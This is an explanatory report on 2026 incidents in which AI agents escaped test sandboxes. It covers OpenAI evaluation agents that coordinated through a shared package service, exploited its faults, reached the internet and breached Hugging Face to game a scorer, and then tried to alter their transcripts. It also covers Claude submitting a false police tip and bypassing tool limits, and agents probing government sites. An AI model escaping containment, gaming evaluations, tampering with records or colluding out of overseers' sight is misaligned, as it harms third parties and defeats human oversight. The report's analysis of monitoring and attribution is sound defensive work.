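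The container was the isolation boundary, and the policy allowed agents to use the package service. This was risky because the service had its own internet access and a great many agents could reach the same copy of it. A fault in the service could let agents reach the internet and leave data for each other.

From May onwards, agents left notes for one another in the service, and they used faults in it to reach the internet. In July, some of them entered Hugging Face's systems, partly by using login credentials that people had accidentally exposed online. OpenAI found that they ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production workers, took full control of at least one production machine and downloaded four private code repositories.

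After OpenAI rebuilt the package service in early July, agents first reached an outside website at 00:06 UTC on 8 July. An agent first gained root access to the virtual machine underneath its container on 9 July. A second agent did the same that night and tried to connect to the internet from the virtual machine, but OpenAI's outbound network controls stopped it. It then reached the internet through the package service. So the container boundary failed, but only after other agents had already reached the internet, and the block on direct connections worked.

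### What each observer saw

| Date | Observer | What it could see | What it concluded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team inside OpenAI | An agent using the message board, and some forbidden internet access | OpenAI's account does not give the team's conclusion |
| 27 June | OpenAI's security monitoring and on-call responders | A port sweep, in which a program tries many network ports to find which ones answer | An ExploitGym run was using the package service as a message board and as a route through the network, but nobody needed to stop the run |
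| 4–5 July | OpenAI's monitoring and incident responders | An outage of the package service, then an unauthorised user and altered settings | Someone had gained administrator control of the service |
| 16 July | Hugging Face | Intruders' commands, stolen credentials and movement between its clusters | A system of autonomous AI agents had attacked it, running on an unknown model |
| 19 July | OpenAI's monitoring | Unusual identity-related requests from accounts connected with the package service | An ExploitGym run was misbehaving, with no known link to Hugging Face |
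| 20 July | Both companies | Parts of each other's evidence | They were probably investigating the same incident |

On 27 June, OpenAI's responders traced the port sweep to the right evaluation and understood that agents were using the package service to communicate. But when the service failed a week later, the leaders of the response did not know that the message board existed, and they treated the outage as a server compromise. Their teams repaired the fault they had found, withdrew the agents' credentials and rebuilt the service. The tests resumed on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet within about a day.

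Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says OpenAI missed and failed to act on several warnings. For 27 June, "failed to act" is a fairer description than "missed".

The rebuild also emptied the message board, which could have destroyed the best evidence of what the agents had been doing. But OpenAI had kept a copy of the old service's storage, which its investigators could still examine.

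Nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that anyone there noticed the attack on Hugging Face while it was happening. The company had monitors that read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works, but they did not run on these tests, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The alert of 19 July came from a separate attack by agents on OpenAI's own research systems. Without that attack, OpenAI might have taken much longer to discover its part in the one on Hugging Face.

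Hugging Face noticed sooner because it was the target. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), it uses a language model to sort through security signals, and a combination of these signals revealed the intrusion. Much of the attack took place over the weekend of 11 and 12 July. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day, which suggests that the weekend slowed its response.

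On 17 July, the day after that disclosure, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

### One credential for many workloads

Many of OpenAI's containers used the same credential to log in to the package service. If a thousand containers each install a package and one of them also leaves a note, the service's log shows the same account name on every line. To find the container that left the note, an investigator needs other evidence, such as the network address each request came from and a record of which run had that address at the time.

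OpenAI's responders evidently had some information of this kind, since they traced the June port sweep to ExploitGym. But an evaluation is much larger than a sandbox, and the ExploitGym experiments that began in July launched tens of thousands of agents.

The shared credential also helped the agents communicate, because it let them all read and write in the same places. They could set up the first message board without exploiting a vulnerability. It made containment harder too, because cancelling a shared credential cuts off every workload that uses it. In late June, agents exploited a fault in the service to gain administrator rights with this ordinary credential, then created their own accounts. On 20 July, responders removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created. An account name chosen by an agent is poor evidence of which agent is using the account.

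OpenAI stopped giving the shared credential to new workloads on 5 and 6 July. This closed one route to administrator rights but did not help trace actions to individual agents, because agents set up the second message board on 8 July without logging in. A separate credential for each run would have helped only if the service had required it for every request. Even then, one agent could have passed its credential to another, and these agents were already posting stolen Hugging Face credentials on the board for others to use.

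### How the companies matched their evidence

The agents had been storing stolen credentials and other material in an account on the storage platform of a third company, which OpenAI calls Organization 1. On 20 July, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files they had preserved from the account, and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them while responding to an intrusion into its own systems. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), OpenAI realised from this reply that the two incidents were one.

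Hugging Face then reported two more matches in its evidence, the hostname of OpenAI's package service and the same Organization 1 account.

The three matches differ in strength. Anyone who finds a leaked credential can use it, so two investigations could find the same credential used by different attackers. OpenAI's report rightly concludes only that the matching credentials make a common incident possible. The hostname is stronger evidence, because an unrelated attacker would have little reason to mention a machine inside OpenAI's research network. The external account is further evidence, because both companies had found it independently. Together the matches are convincing evidence of a common incident, and the agents' transcripts later removed any real doubt.

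Network addresses probably would not have helped Hugging Face trace the intrusion to OpenAI any sooner, because the agents worked from a sandbox at another cloud company. OpenAI's hostname was a better clue, but it is unclear whether anyone at Hugging Face had recognised it before 20 July. Hugging Face had already reported the intrusion to law enforcement when OpenAI publicly named its models as the cause on 21 July, five days after the disclosure, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

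The matches also linked the attack only to OpenAI, not to particular models or runs. To identify those, OpenAI had to connect the external evidence to its own logs and transcripts. A victim of such an attack therefore depends on the agents' operator having kept those records and being willing to search them.

### What Hugging Face reconstructed

Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), published on 27 July, is a technical timeline of the attack. Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) reproduces its summary. The timeline covers about 17,600 actions, sorted into about 6,280 clusters, between 02:28 UTC on 9 July and 14:14 UTC on 13 July.

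Much of this evidence came from outside Hugging Face. While stopping the attack, Hugging Face staff retrieved some of the agents' logs from the sandbox the agents used as a base. They matched these with the company's own logs, including those from the machines that process datasets. The sandbox logs recorded what the agents had tried to do, and Hugging Face's logs helped show the effects on the platform.

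The agents had root access to the sandbox where the first set of logs was stored, so they could have altered those logs. The logs are good evidence where Hugging Face's logs agree with them. For actions that never touched Hugging Face, an investigator would need confirmation from another party.

The total is probably too low as well. Hugging Face's first disclosure described more than 17,000 events as the "full attacker action log", while the later timeline covers only the actions its staff could recover. The start time is also uncertain. OpenAI dates the first code execution on the outside sandbox to 08:30 on 9 July, six hours after Hugging Face's record begins. Hugging Face also counted submissions to a test application that ran there, which may explain the difference.

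Hugging Face first tried to analyse the log with commercial language models, but their safety filters blocked requests that contained real attack commands. It switched to GLM-5.2, a model it could run on its own machines, and finished in hours what it says would usually take days. Running the model locally also kept the stolen credentials in the log from leaving the company.

The investigation found that the only customer content the agents had accessed was five datasets, whose names and files suggested a connection with ExploitGym or CyberGym, a related test. The agents had also read some operational data about search queries. Hugging Face concluded that the whole intrusion was an attempt to cheat by stealing the test's solutions. Adrien Carreira, who co-wrote the timeline, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

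### What the agents' transcripts added

Two researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI examining the agents' behaviour and reasoning during the incident. They published their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Their main sources were more than 70,000 messages and files from the message board and about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' reasoning.

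They found that about 1,200 agents had used the board between 8 and 13 July and about 700 of them had joined the attack. In its timeline, Hugging Face refers to the attacker in the singular, as "the agent". Its earlier disclosure mentioned a swarm of short-lived sandboxes, but Hugging Face could not easily tell from its logs how many separate runs had issued the commands.

The transcripts also changed the explanation of the agents' motive. Agents had found a way to produce the flags without solving the tasks, within four hours according to Greenblatt (2026). But they had read the published description of ExploitGym and expected the scoring program to check how they had obtained each flag. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scorer worked, and much less to steal answers. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check how flags were obtained,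 so the agents could have submitted theirs days earlier.

Hugging Face's theory was reasonable given its evidence, because an agent that opens an ExploitGym dataset to copy the answers leaves much the same record as one that opens it to study the scoring. AgentSight is meant to address this problem by linking an agent's actions to its intent.

Some of what the transcripts contain would leave no trace at Hugging Face. For example, OpenAI quotes an agent that found the message board, called the attack "clearly unethical" and refused to take part. The transcripts also connect the attack to the difficulty of the tasks. Of the 898 tasks, there were 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Wijk and colleagues believe that many of the agents involved had impossible tasks.

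One agent acted as a coordinator. In a random sample of 30 agents, Wijk and colleagues found nine that had received assignments originating with it, sometimes through other agents. A provenance graph of a single container could show that its agent had read something from the package service before acting. To learn who wrote the instruction, an investigator would have to join that graph to the service's records and then to another container's graph.

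The agents' names also confused the investigators. Agents chose their own names, often based on their tasks, and the one that started the main board called itself PHASEONE10841. A later agent with the same task took a similar name and became the coordinator. The investigators at first thought "PHASEONE" meant a stage in one of the agents' projects, and learned only on their third visit that it was a name. The operator could have prevented this confusion by assigning an identity to each run and attaching it to each message.

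The transcripts were not entirely reliable either. Agents wrongly believed that the scorer would read their transcripts, so some tried to alter them. Wijk and colleagues found that about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated contained small falsehoods. OpenAI reports that none of the tampering attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. Both statements can be true only if they refer to different records or different kinds of tampering, and the published accounts do not establish whether they do.

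The numbers should also be treated as approximate because the investigators relied on AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable, to read most of the material, and their data was missing a small part of the activity. They took no payment, but they accepted about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for their experiments. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, but the investigators say they note every removal that was important to their conclusions. *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face*, a later study by a separate group called Swarm traces, examines the traces that the agents left in public.

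### Modal's isolation and its customer's application

The sandbox that the agents used as a base belonged to a customer of Modal, the cloud company that relies on gVisor. The customer had put a CyberGym application online that let anyone run code without logging in. An agent took over the application and gained root access inside the customer's container.

Akshat Bubna, Modal's chief technology officer, told Reuters that neither the company's platform nor its isolation had been compromised (quoted in Willison, 2026). Modal has an interest in saying so, but OpenAI's account is consistent with his. The agents acted inside the customer's own container, and nothing published suggests that they reached Modal's host or another customer's sandbox. Modal's sandbox apparently withstood hostile code with root inside it, as a sandbox should.

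In Prasakis's terms, the "south" boundary, which protects the host, held, but that was little help to Hugging Face. The "north" boundary, which protects everyone else, let the agents send requests to the internet and receive instructions from it. Modal offered a secure place to run code, and its customer in effect opened it to strangers. The customer's application existed to run other people's code, so a monitor that checked only for unexpected programs might have detected nothing unusual. A list of permitted destinations would have been more useful.

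### MicroVMs and denied egress

On 20 July, OpenAI began requiring every workload on this research platform to run in a microVM. At first, it also blocked all outbound network access from the workloads. OpenAI blocked the package service and later removed it from the platform.

These changes address different failures. OpenAI had a new reason to want a separate kernel for each sandbox, because on 19 July agents had used a recently published Linux kernel vulnerability to escape one of the package service's containers and take control of the host machine. But if OpenAI had moved every agent into a microVM in June and left the package service as it was, the agents could still have reached the internet through that service. Denying egress closes that route if no permitted service can reach the internet on an agent's behalf. The virtual machine escapes that Trail of Bits reported are also a reason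 not to rely on microVMs alone.

OpenAI's longer-term plan bars high-risk workloads from both direct internet access and "transitive" access through another machine. It also puts network controls at the sandbox and separate ones around the whole cluster, so code that defeats the first set still has to get past the second. Some workflows may still use a cached internet service, so OpenAI will again have to trust a shared service, although fewer workloads should be able to reach it.

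OpenAI is also adding sensors to its hosts, but these will reveal little about code in a microVM unless OpenAI monitors the guest too. Chain-of-thought monitoring could reveal some of what the host sensors miss. OpenAI now requires it for all tests and reinforcement-learning runs in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools.

OpenAI says its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is encouraging, but the company made this estimate after studying the incident and using what it learned to improve its monitoring of this kind of behaviour. An alert is also only useful if somebody acts on it, and on 27 June nobody stopped the run. The new rule for the most severe alerts may therefore matter as much as the monitors. Under this rule, responders should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30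 minutes that the alert is false.

### The dispute over the lesson

Horatau (2026), in *The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story*, argues that the incident was "just bad design". OpenAI had isolated the agents from one another but given them all access to the same networked component. Horatau points out that browser makers assume an attacker will eventually get through the sandbox, so they add monitoring and further layers of defence to limit the damage. The shared credential, the warnings that had no effect and the quick restart in July all support this reading, because a competent reviewer could have objected to each without knowing anything about language models.

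Schneier, a writer on computer security, asks why the authorities have not charged OpenAI under US computer crime law. He compares the incident with the Morris worm, a 1988 experiment that also escaped its author's control.

OpenAI accepts that its controls and its response were inadequate, but it also calls the incident a "warning shot" about what AI agents can now do. After OpenAI repaired one fault in the package service, agents found others that nobody had known about. Willison (2026) writes in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* that the release notes for a corrected version of Artifactory credit OpenAI staff with reporting eight vulnerabilities. Agents in separate sandboxes also pooled what they learned, so hundreds of agents soon had access to what one had discovered. On this reading, a sandbox will eventually fail if its safety depends on ordinary supporting software having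 no serious faults.

OpenAI looks less careless if the threat was new, so its emphasis on that newness calls for a little caution. Hugging Face has no such interest, and it took a position between the two views. It concluded that the weaknesses were ordinary, but that an attacker working at machine speed can try many more of them and leaves defenders with far more evidence to interpret.

The disagreement depends largely on whether the same agents would have escaped from a better setup, which the incident only partly answers. OpenAI's block on direct connections stopped an agent that already had root on the machine beneath its container, but the package service repeatedly failed to contain agents. This is strong evidence against giving hostile code access to a shared service that can reach the internet. It is much weaker evidence about a sandbox with no outward route, because OpenAI's account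 describes no agent that reached the internet from one.

But many useful agents can't work under those conditions. A coding agent may need to install packages, and a research agent has to read the web. Their isolation must leave at least one route open, so another safeguard must check what passes through it or make the agent less likely to misuse it. In tests after the incident, OpenAI found that the instructions and controlling software from its public products could make agents over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym. If that reduction had applied evenly to the 700 attackers, about seven would have remained, and one agent was enough to start the message board.

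Horatau and OpenAI both recommend much the same approach, using several independent defences and expecting that any one of them may fail. They differ more over how much OpenAI could have known beforehand. OpenAI's own responders had described the message board and the route through the package service eleven days before the agents started the second board.

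## Agent activity recorded by outside websites in 2026

Hugging Face could reconstruct the July intrusion because it had security staff, detailed logs and eventually OpenAI's help. Agents also disturbed websites with far fewer resources in 2026, including a police tip form, a university library and a German wiki. These sites can record the requests they receive, but investigators have to work out which requests came from agents and who was running them.

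### Anthropic's October report

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published on 9 October 2026, describes things Claude did while Anthropic was testing it or using it internally. Anthropic did not name the organisations involved, partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems, and so gave few details. It sorted the cases into four groups, and the table pairs each group with the control Claude seems to have got past.

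| What Claude did | What should have prevented it |
|---|---|
| Exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server | The server's own security |
| Submitted a sensitive form on a real website | Claude's instructions or judgement |
| Reached data that required an access token or a fee | The data provider's access rules |
| Used link-shortening services to get around limits in its web-fetching tool | Anthropic's restrictions on the tool |

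Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic notified each agency and briefed the White House. The company says the cases it has found so far had "minimal real-world impact" and were much less severe than the cybersecurity incidents it disclosed on 30 July and 9 September. Outsiders can't easily check this assessment without knowing which organisations to ask.

Anthropic cut off live web access for its internal evaluations, as Southern (2026) reported in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*. A form that an agent submits by mistake on the live web reaches whoever runs the site, however strong the sandbox is, while nobody outside the company receives one submitted on a test copy. However, tests without the live web are less like the work that customers give these models.

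### The false tip in Philadelphia

On 18 July, Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5 invent example tasks for randomly selected web pages and then carry them out. One of the pages was on PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, a Philadelphia police site. Claude filled in a form there saying that it might have information about an unsolved murder listed on the site, according to *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide* (Anderson, 2026). In a separate case, a Claude model submitted forms to another government website when it should have stopped before submitting.

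The police site therefore received a false statement about a real case. Its server would normally have logged the time and network address of the request, but the published accounts describe nothing in the submission that identified Claude or Anthropic. The identification came from Anthropic, which notified the police on 7 October, 81 days after the tip, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*.

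A person or a filter had marked the tip as spam, which probably limited the harm. According to the Associated Press' *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the police still objected that such "cases involve real victims, grieving families" and called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable".

### Permitted access and late detection

Nothing in these accounts suggests that Claude broke through an isolation boundary. In Philadelphia, it used web access that Anthropic had given it for the task. Claude came closer to breaking through in the link-shortening cases, where it got around a limit that Anthropic had set, but that limit was a policy on tool use. Where Claude ran commands on a server, the failure appears to have been in the server's security.

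Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published in August, describes an earlier review in which the company ran automated monitors over transcripts of recent internal evaluations of unreleased models. Among the evaluations that used Anthropic's sandbox tooling, this review also found no case of a model breaking the boundary to reach outside resources. It did find that models had exploited misconfigured sandboxes, but none of these cases led to a compromise of outside systems. This is reasonable evidence that the boundary held in those tests, but it doesn't cover tests run without that tooling.

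The scope of the August review may help explain why the Philadelphia tip took so long to find. The monitors were looking for escapes and configuration errors, and submitting a form on a public website is neither. Claude Haiku 4.5 had already been released, so a review of unreleased models would not have included it.

Anthropic had also deployed a classifier that checks a model's actions before they run. If it detects aggressive probing of a test environment, an attempt to escape from one, or unexpected internet access, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. The classifier might have let the false tip through, because the agent was supposed to be on the internet.

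### Scans recorded by urlquery.net

Outsiders found other traces of agents by searching public records. urlquery.net is a security service for checking suspicious links. It opens each web address a user submits and publishes a report, unless the user has made the scan private. In *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net*, Cable, Chiu and colleagues (2026) at the research organisation Transluce found about 30,000 scans in these reports, from November 2025 to September 2026, that may have come from agents. The agents seem to have used the service to get around limits on their web access.

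Because no scan was labelled as an agent's work, Cable and colleagues looked for sequences of scans that resembled an agent working through a research task. On 6 March, for example, a person or program tried to retrieve Thai drug-enforcement statistics, starting with a direct request and using more elaborate methods as each attempt failed. The most elaborate method appeared again in thousands of scans from mid-April.

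Those later scans targeted many of the same data sources as a group of agents that had used a wiki as a message board. OpenAI had confirmed that those agents were its own. The scans and the wiki activity also collapsed on the same day, which is good evidence of a connection, since unrelated users would have little reason to stop at the same time.

Three sets of scans went beyond retrieving data and tested websites for security flaws. *Deviant Machines* (2026), a paper on preventing autonomous misalignment, summarises all three. In each case, the agent had an ordinary research task and had failed to get the data by normal means.

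| Dates in 2026 | Target | What the agent did | Evidence linking it to OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25–26 May | University of New Mexico's digital library | Probed for common flaws | No direct link |
| 28 May | Data USA, a public statistics site | Sent 12 probes after a badly formed query | Similar targets, tactics and timing to the wiki agents |
| 20–21 June | Australian Institute of Health and Welfare | Probed the site minutes after a security service blocked a download, then got the same public file from another of the agency's servers | Similar targets, tactics and timing, and probably OpenAI's own statement |

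OpenAI's statement came on 23 September, the day Cable and colleagues published their findings. Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, announced that OpenAI agents had infiltrated several government websites, and OpenAI acknowledged its involvement. Cable and colleagues think these events probably overlap with the Australian case they found, so that case has the strongest attribution of the three. The Data USA attribution is based only on resemblance.

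They saw no sign that any probe succeeded, which seems milder than Albanese's word "infiltrated". Both accounts could be accurate, because the public reports don't include private scans or anything the agents did by another route.

Cable and colleagues are less certain about the earliest activity. The scans from November 2025 came in bursts and sought theme park statistics and Thai government data. They look like attempts to complete a task, and they use some of the same sources as the later scans but simpler methods. The researchers suggest that agents may have learned the later methods over one or more training runs, and say their evidence is consistent with this but does not prove it. OpenAI's training records would test this much better than any number of public scans.

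### The wiki and the search for other sites

The message board was mostly on ProWiki, a German-language wiki host. The agents' web access was meant to be read-only, but the wiki also let them write. *LLM WikiLeaks* (2026), a study of the messages, uses a public reconstruction of the wiki's edits, released on 4 September by a group called collusion.wiki. The reconstruction includes 26 restorations of pages that agents had overwritten.

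The agents identified themselves on the wiki as OpenAI's. This alone would be weak evidence, because anyone can type a company's name into a wiki. OpenAI's confirmation makes the attribution much stronger for the group as a whole, but doesn't establish which run wrote each message.

The messages also contain many web addresses. *LLM WikiLeaks* gives further evidence that the addresses reflect real activity, but warns that agents may never have opened some of them. A wiki's history shows that someone posted an address at a certain time. To confirm a visit, an investigator would need a record from the site at that address or from the agent's operator.

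Volunteers used the wiki messages to look for agents elsewhere. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) describes how Jonas Wiedermann-Möller, an independent German researcher, gave the data to his own AI agent and told it to search for the odd names and repeated phrases the agents used. Within hours of the first news report about the wiki, he was sharing sites that the report had not mentioned. A group he belongs to, Swarmchasers, says it has traced likely agent activity to at least 14 websites.

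An unusual name that appears on two sites is a useful lead, especially if both posts predate the news coverage, because anyone could copy the names once they were public. This kind of search also misses agents that download files without posting anything, since they leave no phrases to find.

In *The Great Escape*, an analysis for the security company Cisco Talos, Fetterman (2026) overstates the evidence by calling the OpenAI-linked activity "fully traceable through public records". Cable and colleagues say their records are incomplete, and *LLM WikiLeaks* can't confirm every visit. Swarm traces, the outside investigation of the Hugging Face intrusion, also found that agents had tried to remove traces of their work.

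### Earlier activity on Hugging Face

The security company SentinelOne has traced what it calls illicit activity by OpenAI agents on Hugging Face. *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?* (Green, 2026) cites SentinelOne's report among several outside investigations that keep finding more agent activity on public websites. Claims Journal's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Probed Hugging Face for Weaknesses* (2026) reports that agents had hijacked Hugging Face users' accounts and probed the site for weaknesses as early as May, nearly two months before the main intrusion.

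An account name is normally one of the best clues a website has to who is acting. If the account was hijacked, though, the site's log may record every action correctly and still list them all under the name of a user who knew nothing about them.

Investigators also should not assume that every unexplained agent belongs to OpenAI. Green notes that Anthropic and Google have had incidents too. Agents from different companies may behave alike when they face the same obstacle, so similar tactics are weaker evidence of who operates an agent than a shared private hostname or an operator's own transcript.

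### What a remote service can attribute

Suppose the example script's web request uploads report.txt to a public website. The table shows how far the site's records can take an investigator.

| What the site can record | What it can show | What it usually can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Time | When the request arrived | When the agent received the task |
| Network address | Which machine or service connected to the site | Which of several sandboxes behind that address sent the request |
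| Account | Whose login the sender used | Whether the owner, an agent or a thief used it |
| Content | The uploaded text, form entries and page edits | Which file the text came from, or which instruction led to the upload |

If an agent has another service open a page, the website logs that service's address rather than the agent's, and an investigator has to ask the service who made the request.

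The number of requests a website receives doesn't show how many agents sent them. OpenAI agents allegedly scanned a United Nations data hub more than 16,000 times in three months, or roughly 180 times a day (Hale, 2026, *OpenAI agents allegedly scanned a UN data hub over 16,000 times*). One persistent agent or many brief ones could have made those scans.

*Known By Their Actions* (Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues, 2026) examines whether websites can identify the model behind a browser agent by passively observing its behavior. The study used 14 leading models in four web environments, with tasks such as finding information and shopping. It treats identification as a security risk because an attacker who knows the model can choose attacks that work against it. Even a correct identification would tell the site only which model the agent uses, and thousands of customers' agents may use the same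 one.

Cloudflare's *Bot Information for AGI Agent Verified* describes an assistant from the company AGI, Inc. that takes actions and makes purchases for its users. The assistant signs its requests, and the company publishes the keys for checking the signatures, so a website can verify that a request came from this service. Cloudflare also labels the assistant's access "intermediary", which means end users can control it. A valid signature therefore does not show which user asked for a purchase. If several sandboxes share a key, it also does not show which of them sent the request.

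If the Philadelphia tip had carried such a signature, the police could have known in July which company to contact. Anthropic would still have had to find the run, but it could have searched its transcripts for the text of the tip, which was probably distinctive enough to identify one session. An ordinary request for a public file is much harder to trace. If a hundred runs had the same research task and requested the same file within a minute, the website's record could match all of them.
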